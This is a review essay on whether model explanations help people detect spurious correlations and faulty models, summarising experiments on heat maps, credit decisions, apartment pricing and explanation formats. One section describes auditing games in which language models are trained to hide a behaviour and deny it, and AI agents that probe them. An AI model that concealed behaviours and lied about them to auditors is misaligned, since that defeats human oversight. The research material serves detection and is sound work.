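In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on the same scale from 1 to 5. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, scores from the concept-based method TCAV, or the training images that had most influenced an output. A control group, which the first study lacked, saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group of participants, but not the rest, that the model might rely on spurious signals.

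The planted signals in this study were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To test whether a model had the defect, the team added the signal to images that the model had not assigned to the linked class. They called a model defective if this changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if none of the signals did so more than 10% of the time.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
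|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are medians, and an asterisk marks a condition that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the defective model, and their median was 2.

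People who received no warning gave the defective model a 3 with any of the explanations and a 4 without one, so explanations still lowered approval but did not produce rejection. The practical value of this effect depends on what a reviewer does with a 3, the middle of the scale. An employment office that isn't sure about a scorer might ask the seller for more tests, or it might go ahead because nobody has found a definite fault. The experiment did not include a yes-or-no question that would settle this.

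The influential training images seem to have made people more cautious in general. Without a warning, people who saw them rated both the sound and the defective model 3, while people in the control condition rated both 4. Heat maps and concept scores did better, since people who saw them without a warning rated the sound model one point above the defective one.

The warning may not have made reviewers better at telling the models apart. Among those who saw TCAV scores, median ratings for both the defective model and the sound one were one point lower with the warning, so the gap between them stayed at one point. That is what would happen if the warning simply made reviewers stricter. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be sure, and some of the figures may be noise. In the control condition, for example, reviewers who received a warning rated the defective model above the sound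 one.

About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. The group included 30 researchers and 21 practitioners, while 52 reported no familiarity with the field. The medians combine all participants, so they don't show how the 52 did. If anything, the results probably overstate how well lay reviewers would do, although knowledge of the subject can help in other ways.

### The steps from signal to rejection

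An explanation leads a reviewer to reject a defective model only if four things happen. The reviewer has to look at a case that contains the spurious signal, and the explanation has to highlight that signal. The reviewer then has to recognise the signal as a fault and give that fault more weight than the model's good predictions. If any of these steps fails, the reviewer will probably approve the model.

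Adebayo and colleagues also trained models to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, and put a hospital tag on every image from one age group. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so a reviewer who sees only untagged X-rays has to notice another sign that the model is defective.

On such X-rays, heat maps from the defective model looked different from those of a sound model. On a similarity index where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0, the maps from three of the four methods tested scored between 0.35 and 0.39. But a reviewer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and the difference wouldn't indicate a tag anyway.

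The other kinds of explanation depend even more on what the reviewer thinks to check. With TCAV, somebody has to suspect the tag and test it as a concept. When the team tested only other concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of the defective and sound models. With influential training images, the reviewer has to start from an X-ray with a tag and then notice that the training images also have tags.

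The same problem would arise at the employment office. Suppose the closed branch's code appears in 3% of client files. A reviewer who reads explanations for 20 random files has a 46% chance of seeing the code, and would need to read about 100 for a 95% chance. Choosing the files deliberately works better. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that picks a small set of cases covering as many of the model's influential features as possible. In the religion experiment, workers who saw these cases chose the better classifier more often than workers who saw random ones.

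How well explanations reveal a signal depends on what the signal is. Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal. The similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 when the signal was a tag on hand X-rays, but between 0.13 and 0.21 when it was a blurred background. TCAV also struggled to detect the blur, even when the team tested for it directly.

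Heat maps can also highlight a signal that the model ignores. When the researchers gave tagged X-rays to a sound model, the maps still resembled the ideal map for a defective one, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. A reviewer who rejects every model whose heat map highlights the tag will therefore reject some sound ones.

**Recognising a fault.** Most people know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, but other faulty signals are harder to recognise. At the employment office, a branch code could easily look like a sensible measure of the local job market, and a reviewer would see the problem only if they knew the branch had closed.

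People may miss even fairly obvious faults in an AI. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, simulated an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each answer, they showed other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Participants could infer what the AI used from what these images had in common, such as the person's distance from the tracks or the scenery. They rated the AI higher when it kept track of relevant features such as distance, but Müller and Klausing conclude that people may not recognise when an AI relies on irrelevant ones.

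Influential training images can even make a defective model look better. Adebayo and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the same class as the image under review. The share rose when the model relied on a spurious signal, although a high share ought to be a sign that the model had learned the right thing. They warn that the measure could give reviewers false confidence.

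A spurious signal often improves a model's test results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high until the model is used on data from somewhere else. The reviewer then has to weigh a strange heat map against a high accuracy figure.

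A defective model can also have high accuracy. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but a model that predicted everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. A reviewer who knew only the first figure might well conclude that the model was good.

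These failures compound. If the employment office's reviewer reads 20 random files and then completes each of the three later steps 80% of the time, the chance of rejecting the scorer because of the branch code is only about 23%. If the reviewer were given a file containing the code at the start, the chance would be 51%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest why a method that highlights the signal correctly in a laboratory can still make little difference to verdicts.

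### When a bad heat map changes nothing

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether people trust a model less when its explanations are obviously bad. They asked 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers to guess people's ages from photographs, and paid the best performers a bonus. Most workers also saw a model's prediction, and some of those saw a heat map too, with a short guide to reading it and an instruction to take it into account.

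The predictions always came from the same reasonably accurate model, but the heat maps came from three sources. Some were the model's own and mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. Others came from a second model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, and these often highlighted the wall behind the person. The rest were random blobs near the edge of the picture.

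| What workers saw | Mean error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own heat map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the background model's heat map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random heat map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's predictions improved workers' accuracy, but adding a heat map of any kind made no significant difference to accuracy or trust. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each guess was to the model's prediction. Workers later rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, giving the real ones an average of 5.37 out of 7, the background ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71.

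Some workers noticed that the maps were wrong. One wrote that the AI did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

Using the predictions despite the heat maps was sensible for guessing ages, because the model was decent. Anyone who had rejected them because of the heat map would probably have done worse. Doing the same in a deployment review is dangerous, because a model that relies on the wall in a photo may fail when the wall is repainted. The experiment therefore shows how people treat single outputs, and they might be more careful if asked to approve the whole system. The null result on trust is also fairly imprecise. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about a year in accuracy, but the data are compatible with random heat maps pushing guesses almost a year and a half further from the model's predictions.

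Studies of doctors have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heat maps as well, which was not a significant improvement over the predictions alone. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. It also says there is only thin evidence that heat maps let readers catch a model relying on the wrong part of an image. These clinicians, too, were judging individual patients and were not asked whether a hospital should use the AI.

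### AI auditors and language models

Researchers have recently also planted defects in language models, but with AI agents instead of human reviewers. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the deployment question from the two dog-breed studies with people judging a language model.

The closest equivalent is an auditing game, in which researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour and deny it, then measure whether a tool helps an investigator find the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. Several tools that worked well on their own failed to improve the agent's results. The agent did best with black-box tools, which only send the model prompts and read its replies, although tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped. The most effective black-box tools used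 other AI models to write varied prompts.

Similarly, heat maps for the dog-breed classifiers showed the signal, but reviewers didn't reject the model. The success of varied prompts also suggests that a large part of an AI investigator's work, like that of a person looking through client files, is finding an input that triggers the fault.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models' behaviour, points out that researchers implant the hidden behaviours with narrow extra training, and that results can vary a lot with how they do it. *AuditBench* likewise found that models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

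AI auditors may search for flaws more thoroughly than people do, but they also raise false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined 32 medical prediction models with access only to their predictions. The researchers set in advance the rules for judging its reports. The language model found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported proved false when the researchers checked them against the prediction models. A hospital that received such a report would still need someone to tell the real faults from the false alarms.

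## Why more detail can make errors harder to notice

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who read more about how an algorithm reached its decisions were worse overall at spotting the wrong ones. The finding comes from a large randomised experiment by researchers from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, and the University of Warwick. It suggests that when an explanation fails to expose a fault, a fuller one may not help. However, participants judged single decisions as if they were the customer, and were not asked whether a lender should use the algorithm at all.

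### Five credit card decisions

The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant judged five applications. For each one, they saw the applicant's profile, which they were told to treat as true, the lender's decision, and a message about how an algorithm had helped to make it. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct answer.

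The algorithm was a decision tree, which sorts applicants using a series of simple questions. The team built it from real credit files to predict whether a person would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Everyone saw the same five profiles and decisions, along with one of four explanations assigned at random.

| Explanation | What the lender's message showed |
|---|---|
| Data description | All six facts available to the algorithm, the average for past applicants, and the source of each fact. A note said that the algorithm does not always consider all of them. |
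| Feature attribution | Only the facts that the algorithm used for this applicant, how important each was, and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval. |
| Combination | The same facts as the feature attribution, with their importance and effect, plus averages and sources. |
| Combination with rule | Everything in the combination, plus the exact rule, such as "reject if the applicant has more than 0.5 debt collection accounts" (in practice, one or more). |

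The algorithm was right about two applicants and wrongly rejected the other three. One rejection came from wrong input data. The lender's message listed a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile, so participants could find the error by comparing the two.

The other two errors were in the algorithm's logic. In one, the applicant really did have a debt collection account, but the algorithm based the rejection on that alone. It did not factor in their £180,000 income, their lack of late payments, or their use of only 11% of their credit limit. In the other, the algorithm factored in a late payment and heavy use of existing credit, but not an income of £280,000.

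The first column of results gives the share of participants who judged correctly with the data description. The other columns give the difference from that share in percentage points.

| Decision | Data description | Feature attribution | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
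| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Over-reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The losses in the top row and the bottom two rows are all statistically significant, as are the two small gains on wrong input data. The overall figures depend on the mix of cases, and two of the five decisions rested on flawed logic. If most errors came from mistyped data instead, people with feature attributions would do slightly better than people with the data description.

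The last two groups saw the same table, but only one also saw the rule, so comparing them isolates the rule's effect. Adding the rule lowered the share who caught the over-reliance from 71% to 59%, the ignored feature from 36% to 31%, and the wrong input data from 95% to 93%. It made no significant difference to the correct decisions.

Participants who challenged a decision also picked their reason from a list, and the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how often they chose the right one. For the ignored feature, 61% of challengers with the data description chose the right reason, compared with 41% to 45% of those with the other explanations. Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that about 31% of people with the data description challenged that decision for the right reason, compared with 14% to 16% of the others. For wrong input data, people with the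 data description did worse, at about 64% compared with 73% to 76% for the others. The over-reliance case is harder to interpret because most people who challenged it chose the very similar reason that the algorithm had ignored something important.

Each group had more than 2,000 people, so the large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But each type of error appeared in only one application, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the error type from the effect of other details about that applicant.

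The researchers' standard for a wrong decision is also debatable, because they counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicant on £280,000 had a recent late payment, had paid off 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit, so a cautious lender might reasonably have rejected them. Some participants who accepted that rejection may have disagreed with the researchers rather than missed an error.

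The experiment also had no group without an explanation. Belton and colleagues argue that asking people to judge a decision without any information about how the lender made it would not have been very informative. But participants in such a group would still have seen the decision and the profile, where a high income is visible. They could not have found the wrong input data, but they might have caught the other two errors as often as participants who saw an explanation. The experiment therefore ranks four explanations without showing that any of them is better than none.

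### Better informed and more willing to object

Participants who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt better informed. The share who said they had enough information was 62% with the data description and 74% to 78% with the other explanations. The share who felt confident about challenging a decision rose from 72% to 78% with feature attributions and to 76% with either combination.

Belton and colleagues see a disconnect between how people performed and how they rated themselves. But the question was how confident people would feel disagreeing with an algorithm-assisted decision "if you thought it was wrong". This measures readiness to object, not certainty about a verdict. Someone may feel able to object but see nothing to object to, so the answers can't be turned into a figure for overconfidence.

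The detailed explanations taught people what drove the algorithm, but people who saw them still accepted more of its bad decisions. When asked which change would most help a rejected applicant, 67% of the data description group correctly chose fewer debt collection accounts, compared with 83% to 85% of the other groups.

On another question, the rule seems to have misled participants. The algorithm only flagged risky applications for staff to review, and every message said that it did not decide alone. With the data description, 46% of participants identified this role correctly, but only 34% did with the rule. The rule ended with the words "then Reject the application", which may have made the process look automatic.

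### Two hypotheses about the cause

Belton and colleagues' first hypothesis is that an error is harder to spot when there is more information around it. This fits the case where the input data was wrong. The data description listed six facts, while the other explanations listed only the debt collection account, so the mistake stood out more in those.

Their second hypothesis is that when people are told the algorithm's logic, they check whether the lender followed the rule but don't question the rule itself. On this view, a participant who reads that the lender rejects anyone with a debt collection account checks that the applicant has one and stops there, without considering whether it makes sense to reject somebody earning £180,000 a year for a single such account.

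Belton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested neither hypothesis, but some of its results count against salience as an explanation for the losses. In the over-reliance case, the table in the data description had 18 entries, not counting labels, while the feature attribution had three and the combination had five. People with the longest table caught the error most often, so the number of entries alone can't explain why the others missed it. In this experiment, "more detail" often meant more about the algorithm's reasoning and less about the applicant.

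Rule-following explains the harm done by the rule better than length does. The rule was a short sentence with one condition in the over-reliance case, and a longer rule with four conditions in the ignored-feature case. If length caused the harm, the longer rule should have removed more of the correct challenges, but it removed about 14% of them, while the shorter rule removed about 17%.

However, much of the gap between the data description and the other explanations could come from what the lender's message included, even if the explanations didn't change how anyone reasoned. Only the data description repeated the applicant's high income in the message, beside an average of £43,166, and only it noted that the algorithm might not consider everything listed. The other groups could find the income in the profile, but nothing in the message drew their attention to it. These differences can't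 explain the effect of adding the rule, because both combination groups saw identical tables.

Participants may also have assumed that a firm rule was the lender's policy and that a challenge would be pointless. Every message said the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason.

An experiment could test whether the harm comes from the amount of text or from reviewers following the rule. Every group would see the full list of facts. One group would also see the rule, another would see an equally long but irrelevant passage, and a third would see the rule and say whether it was sensible before judging the application. If the irrelevant passage did as much harm as the rule, the amount of text would be the cause. If assessing the rule first removed the harm, rule-following would be the more likely cause.

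### Apartment prices and a visible formula

An earlier paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), came closer to testing why detail gets in the way. It reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants used a model to help them estimate what apartments in one part of Manhattan had sold for.

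Everyone who had the model saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The groups differed in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether participants could see its formula. The two-fact version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The formula works fairly well for ordinary apartments but ignores the number of bedrooms. The team therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for two bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. A participant who noticed this should have estimated a much lower price than the model did.

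In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not. The effect was small, roughly $37,000 or a fifth of a standard deviation, based on the variance figures in the paper. The second experiment, with 750 new participants, scaled prices down to typical American levels, and the effect was about a third of a standard deviation. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula did not stay significantly closer to the model's price in either experiment.

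The formula helped people understand the model, and those who saw the two-fact version were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model without a formula, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model. People who saw a formula with all eight facts had the most to read and made the largest errors in the first two experiments, both in predicting the model's output and in estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so it deserves a little less weight.

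The 1,000 participants in the third experiment estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model, then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the inflated price than those who didn't. Making their own estimates may have forced them to look at the apartment first.

Another possible explanation was anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price. People with the formula guessed well, so for the odd apartment they started with a number that was far too high. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped this step, but people with the formula were still at a disadvantage, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it.

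In the fourth experiment, half the participants also saw a message in red pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates overall, and among participants who saw it, there was no longer a significant difference between those who were shown the formula and those who weren't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that people had overlooked the odd layout because the formula overloaded them with information.

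This is better evidence about attention than anything in the FCA experiment, but it is still indirect. The message included an instruction to take the layout into account, so it hinted at an answer as well as drawing attention to the layout. It also appeared only beside apartments that the model had overpriced. Nobody tested whether the red message would make people distrust good predictions, which it might, since the warning in one of the dog-breed experiments seemed to make people stricter about sound models too.

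### When extra detail helps

In both the apartment experiments and the FCA's, everyone had the clue on their screen, and the added material was about how the model worked. The harm may depend less on how much people read than on where the material directs their attention.

Detailed explanations can also be hard to use because they are long. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) tested explanations of an AI that translates ordinary questions into database queries. Participants who received the most detailed explanations complained that the long series of steps made it difficult to tell right results from wrong ones. Those explanations helped participants with hard questions, although they made little difference on the hardest ones.

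In other settings, seeing inside a model does no measurable harm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how their model worked made somewhat smaller errors when forecasting bike demand than people who could not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but it was in the opposite direction from the result for the three-bathroom apartment.

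The clearest benefit appears in a lending experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), whose participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

The rule in the FCA's over-reliance case also showed the fault clearly, but a debt collection account is a plausible reason to refuse somebody credit, so a rule that considers nothing else can still look fair. Most people already know that a borrower's race is a bad reason. Extra detail seems most useful when the fault looks wrong as soon as someone sees it, and least useful when the fault is an omission or an ordinary-looking rule that goes too far.

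### From one decision to a whole system

An exact rule is more useful in a deployment review than in a credit card application. A rejected applicant has only one case and a few minutes, while the head of the employment office can apply the rule to thousands of past clients and count the results. Suppose the seller discloses that the scorer gives a score below 50 to anyone over 50 who has been out of work for more than a year. If the office's records show that 60% of such clients found work within six months, the forecast is wrong for most of them. Without the rule, the office might never have thought to check that group.

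Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the weakness in their own model by looking at its formula. They saw that it would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments around that flaw. They note that this would have been harder with a model they could not see into. Seeing the formula helped them examine the model as a whole, even though it hindered people pricing a single apartment.

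*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) makes a theoretical case for explanations at this level. It considers a regulator who restricts which credit-scoring models a lender may use, based on an explanation of each model. In calculations with credit data, restrictions based on a simple explanation reduced the disparity in loan approvals between groups with only a small loss of predictive power. Restrictions based on explanations aimed at that disparity reduced it further. But the calculations model a regulator who never overlooks anything, so they show how much a good explanation could help a reviewer who used it perfectly. The FCA experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will use explanations that well.

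The rule-following problem could be worse in a deployment review than in the experiment. Much of an auditor's job is checking whether an organisation followed its documented procedures, and Belton and colleagues suspect their participants of the same habit. An auditor could confirm that the scorer applies its published rule to every client and approve the scorer without asking whether the rule is any good. The FCA experiment can't show whether professional auditors do this, because its participants came from a general online panel.

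Participants in the experiment also had a reason to look for mistakes that a procurement officer who needs a system by the end of the year does not, because all three errors were wrongful rejections and participants imagined themselves as the person rejected. The officer has a reason to avoid finding mistakes. In Chan's experiment, participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. A procurement office that needs a system soon might similarly leave the most awkward pages of a report unread.

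Most systems would also not come with explanations this good. Belton and colleagues could describe their algorithm's logic accurately in a sentence or two because it was a small decision tree. For a more complex system, a short rule would usually be an approximation, and a reviewer who checked only whether the system followed the rule could miss every case where it didn't.

Feeling well informed is a poor guide to whether an explanation works. This finding should transfer most easily to other settings because it doesn't depend on the details of credit cards, and the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had a similar result.

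An explanation that lists only the features a scorer uses doesn't show what the scorer leaves out, which for the returning carers might be the reason for a gap in their work history. Reviewers could ask the seller to list everything the office holds on a client and mark the items the scorer ignores, so that they could see such an omission. This would be more specific than the FCA's data description, which said only that the algorithm might not consider every item.

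Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. In a deployment review, the head of the office could write down which facts about a client ought to matter, and for which clients the scorer is most likely to fail, before opening the seller's explanation. The third apartment experiment gives some support for this order, but only for people pricing one apartment at a time.

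## How format and wording affect confidence and changes of mind

A seller can present the same explanation as a paragraph, a chart, or a tool that lets the office change a client's details and see how the score changes. Experiments suggest that the format affects how people rate an AI system and how readily they give up their own answers.

### Text, charts and highlighting

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people on Prolific to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants studied a table of grades, finances and family background, chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw which facts had contributed to it, shown as coloured highlighting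 in the table, a bar chart, or several paragraphs of text.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text most often misled people without AI experience, who gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time. They switched from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion only slightly more often (76.7%), so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Bar charts most often misled people with AI experience, who switched to 59.0% of wrong suggestions and 53.0% of correct ones. They did better with text, switching to 36.9% of wrong suggestions and 51.1% of correct ones.

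These rates come from small groups. The analysis covers 283 people, of whom 74 saw text, 63 a bar chart, 74 highlighting and 72 no explanation. Spillner and colleagues don't state how many people in each group had AI experience, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Across all formats, wrong suggestions misled experienced people 32.3% of the time and inexperienced people 40.2% of the time. The combined rate was 34%, which implies that roughly four in five of these answers came from experienced people. If the text group had a similar mix, the 73.3% would come from about 15 people, each of whom saw at most four wrong suggestions. The 59.0% would come from about 50 people.

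The comparison with no explanation has another weakness, because the team changed the AI between two rounds of data collection. In the first round, which tested highlighting and no explanation, the team chose the AI's suggestions themselves. In the second, which tested text and bar charts, a simple model produced them. The AI was equally accurate in both rounds, but it may have been wrong about different students.

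Spillner and colleagues also describe people as 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as likely with a bar chart. These figures are odds ratios, so reading them as likelihoods overstates the change. If 36% of people would switch without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 means 79% would switch with text, a little over twice as many. The estimate for text is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22.

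The text may have been persuasive partly because it contained more than the chart. ChatGPT wrote it from the same kind of importance scores but added its own reasons. In one example, the AI being explained had counted the unemployment rate at enrolment in a student's favour. ChatGPT explained that the economy was relatively stable, which might have helped the student find part-time work. Nothing in the scores supported this explanation. Fluent text can make a factor sound sensible when it would look odd in a bar chart. At the employment office, a reviewer might question a bar labelled "branch code" but probably wouldn't question a sentence about weak demand for labour in that district.

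Adding text to a chart can raise people's ratings of their understanding and trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining AI systems in seven scenarios, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gains were largest for people who had seen the fewest such explanations before. The study did not test whether people actually understood the systems better, and the FCA's participants felt better informed when given explanations that led them to miss more errors.

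People may not read an explanation closely if they already agree with its conclusion. Spillner and colleagues hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. That explanation was about a student on whom the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer. In general, people spent only about half as long on suggestions that matched their own view as on those that didn't. A procurement officer who expects to approve a scorer might skim its explanations in the same way.

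### Letting people change the inputs

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared static explanations of an algorithm for graduate school admissions with interactive ones, which let people try their own cases. The 199 participants came from Mechanical Turk, and 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

The algorithm added up weighted facts about an applicant, such as test scores and grades, and sorted applicants into four categories from strong reject to strong accept. Two groups of participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update, while two others browsed 20 fixed profiles. In each format, one of the two groups also saw a bar chart of how the facts added up to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered.

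Everyone then answered 12 questions about how the algorithm worked. The team hid the names of three facts so that participants could not answer questions about them from common sense.

| What participants saw | Right answers, of 12 | Extra minutes spent | Self-rated understanding, 1–7 | Trust, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | – | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
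| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles and bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that interactive explanations improved scores by about two questions over static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. The group averages suggest slightly smaller differences, of 1.5 to 1.8 questions and a little over four minutes. The published estimate seems to include people who saw only the list in the static group. Either way, the gain is substantial, and an office choosing a system for thousands of clients can easily spare the time.

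Trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Some participants wrote that they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, or that an algorithm, unlike a person, could not consider exceptions. Explaining the algorithm better does not address either objection. The experiment set no standard for how much trust the algorithm deserved, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily a failure.

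Interactive tools appeal to reviewers mainly because they let them test a suspicion. A reviewer who wonders about the branch code can change only that and see whether the score drops. But the reviewer still has to think of changing it, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether people find faults nobody has pointed out.

### Stating uncertainty and limitations

A seller can also tell reviewers how certain a system is of its answers. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people on Prolific used a language model to check eight factual claims. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two pieces of evidence. Seventy people also read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, 69 read an explanation of its verdict, and the other 69 read a restatement of the verdict and percentage. For each claim, participants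 chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

People used 62.6% of the verdicts with a stated certainty above 50%, and 46.5% of those below it. The stated certainty seems to have mattered, but it came from the model and the researchers did not assign it at random. People may therefore have doubted the low-certainty verdicts because the claims themselves were harder.

Explaining the uncertainty in words did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. They used 51.8% of verdicts with the uncertainty explanation, 57.8% with the verdict explanation and 54.2% with neither. Some uncertainty explanations were hard to follow. For a claim about wind turbines, one listed part of a sentence as raising the model's certainty and another part of the same sentence as lowering it.

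A stated probability is only useful if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. University students in science and engineering answered ten questions with an AI that got four of them wrong. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern. In the other, 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table shows how often students found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

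| What students saw with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 16.2% | 47.5% |

On the puzzles, probabilities seemed to help more, although the differences between the kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The AI's probabilities were often spread over several options, so students may have seen that its answer was uncertain. On the LSAT questions, the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students got 72.5% of all the LSAT questions right with its written explanations, 47.0% with its probabilities and 48.5% with its answer alone.

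Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Students could check each step of an argument against the question in front of them, which is much harder for a reviewer reading why a scorer rated a client at 30. The two experiments also used different AI models, so the type of task may not be the only reason their results differed.

There is less evidence on the effect of stating limitations. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes that designers identify what an explanation leaves unspecified and add a complementary explanation to prevent misreadings. For example, a feature attribution for one client might come with a warning that age may count differently for other clients. The FCA's note that its algorithm did not always consider every fact described a limitation of this kind, but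 the experiment did not isolate the note's effect.

### When confidence rises without accuracy

In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles each. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a language model's explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer both times.

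| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The rise was statistically significant but small, at a fifth of a point. No group answered a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise could come from having longer to think.

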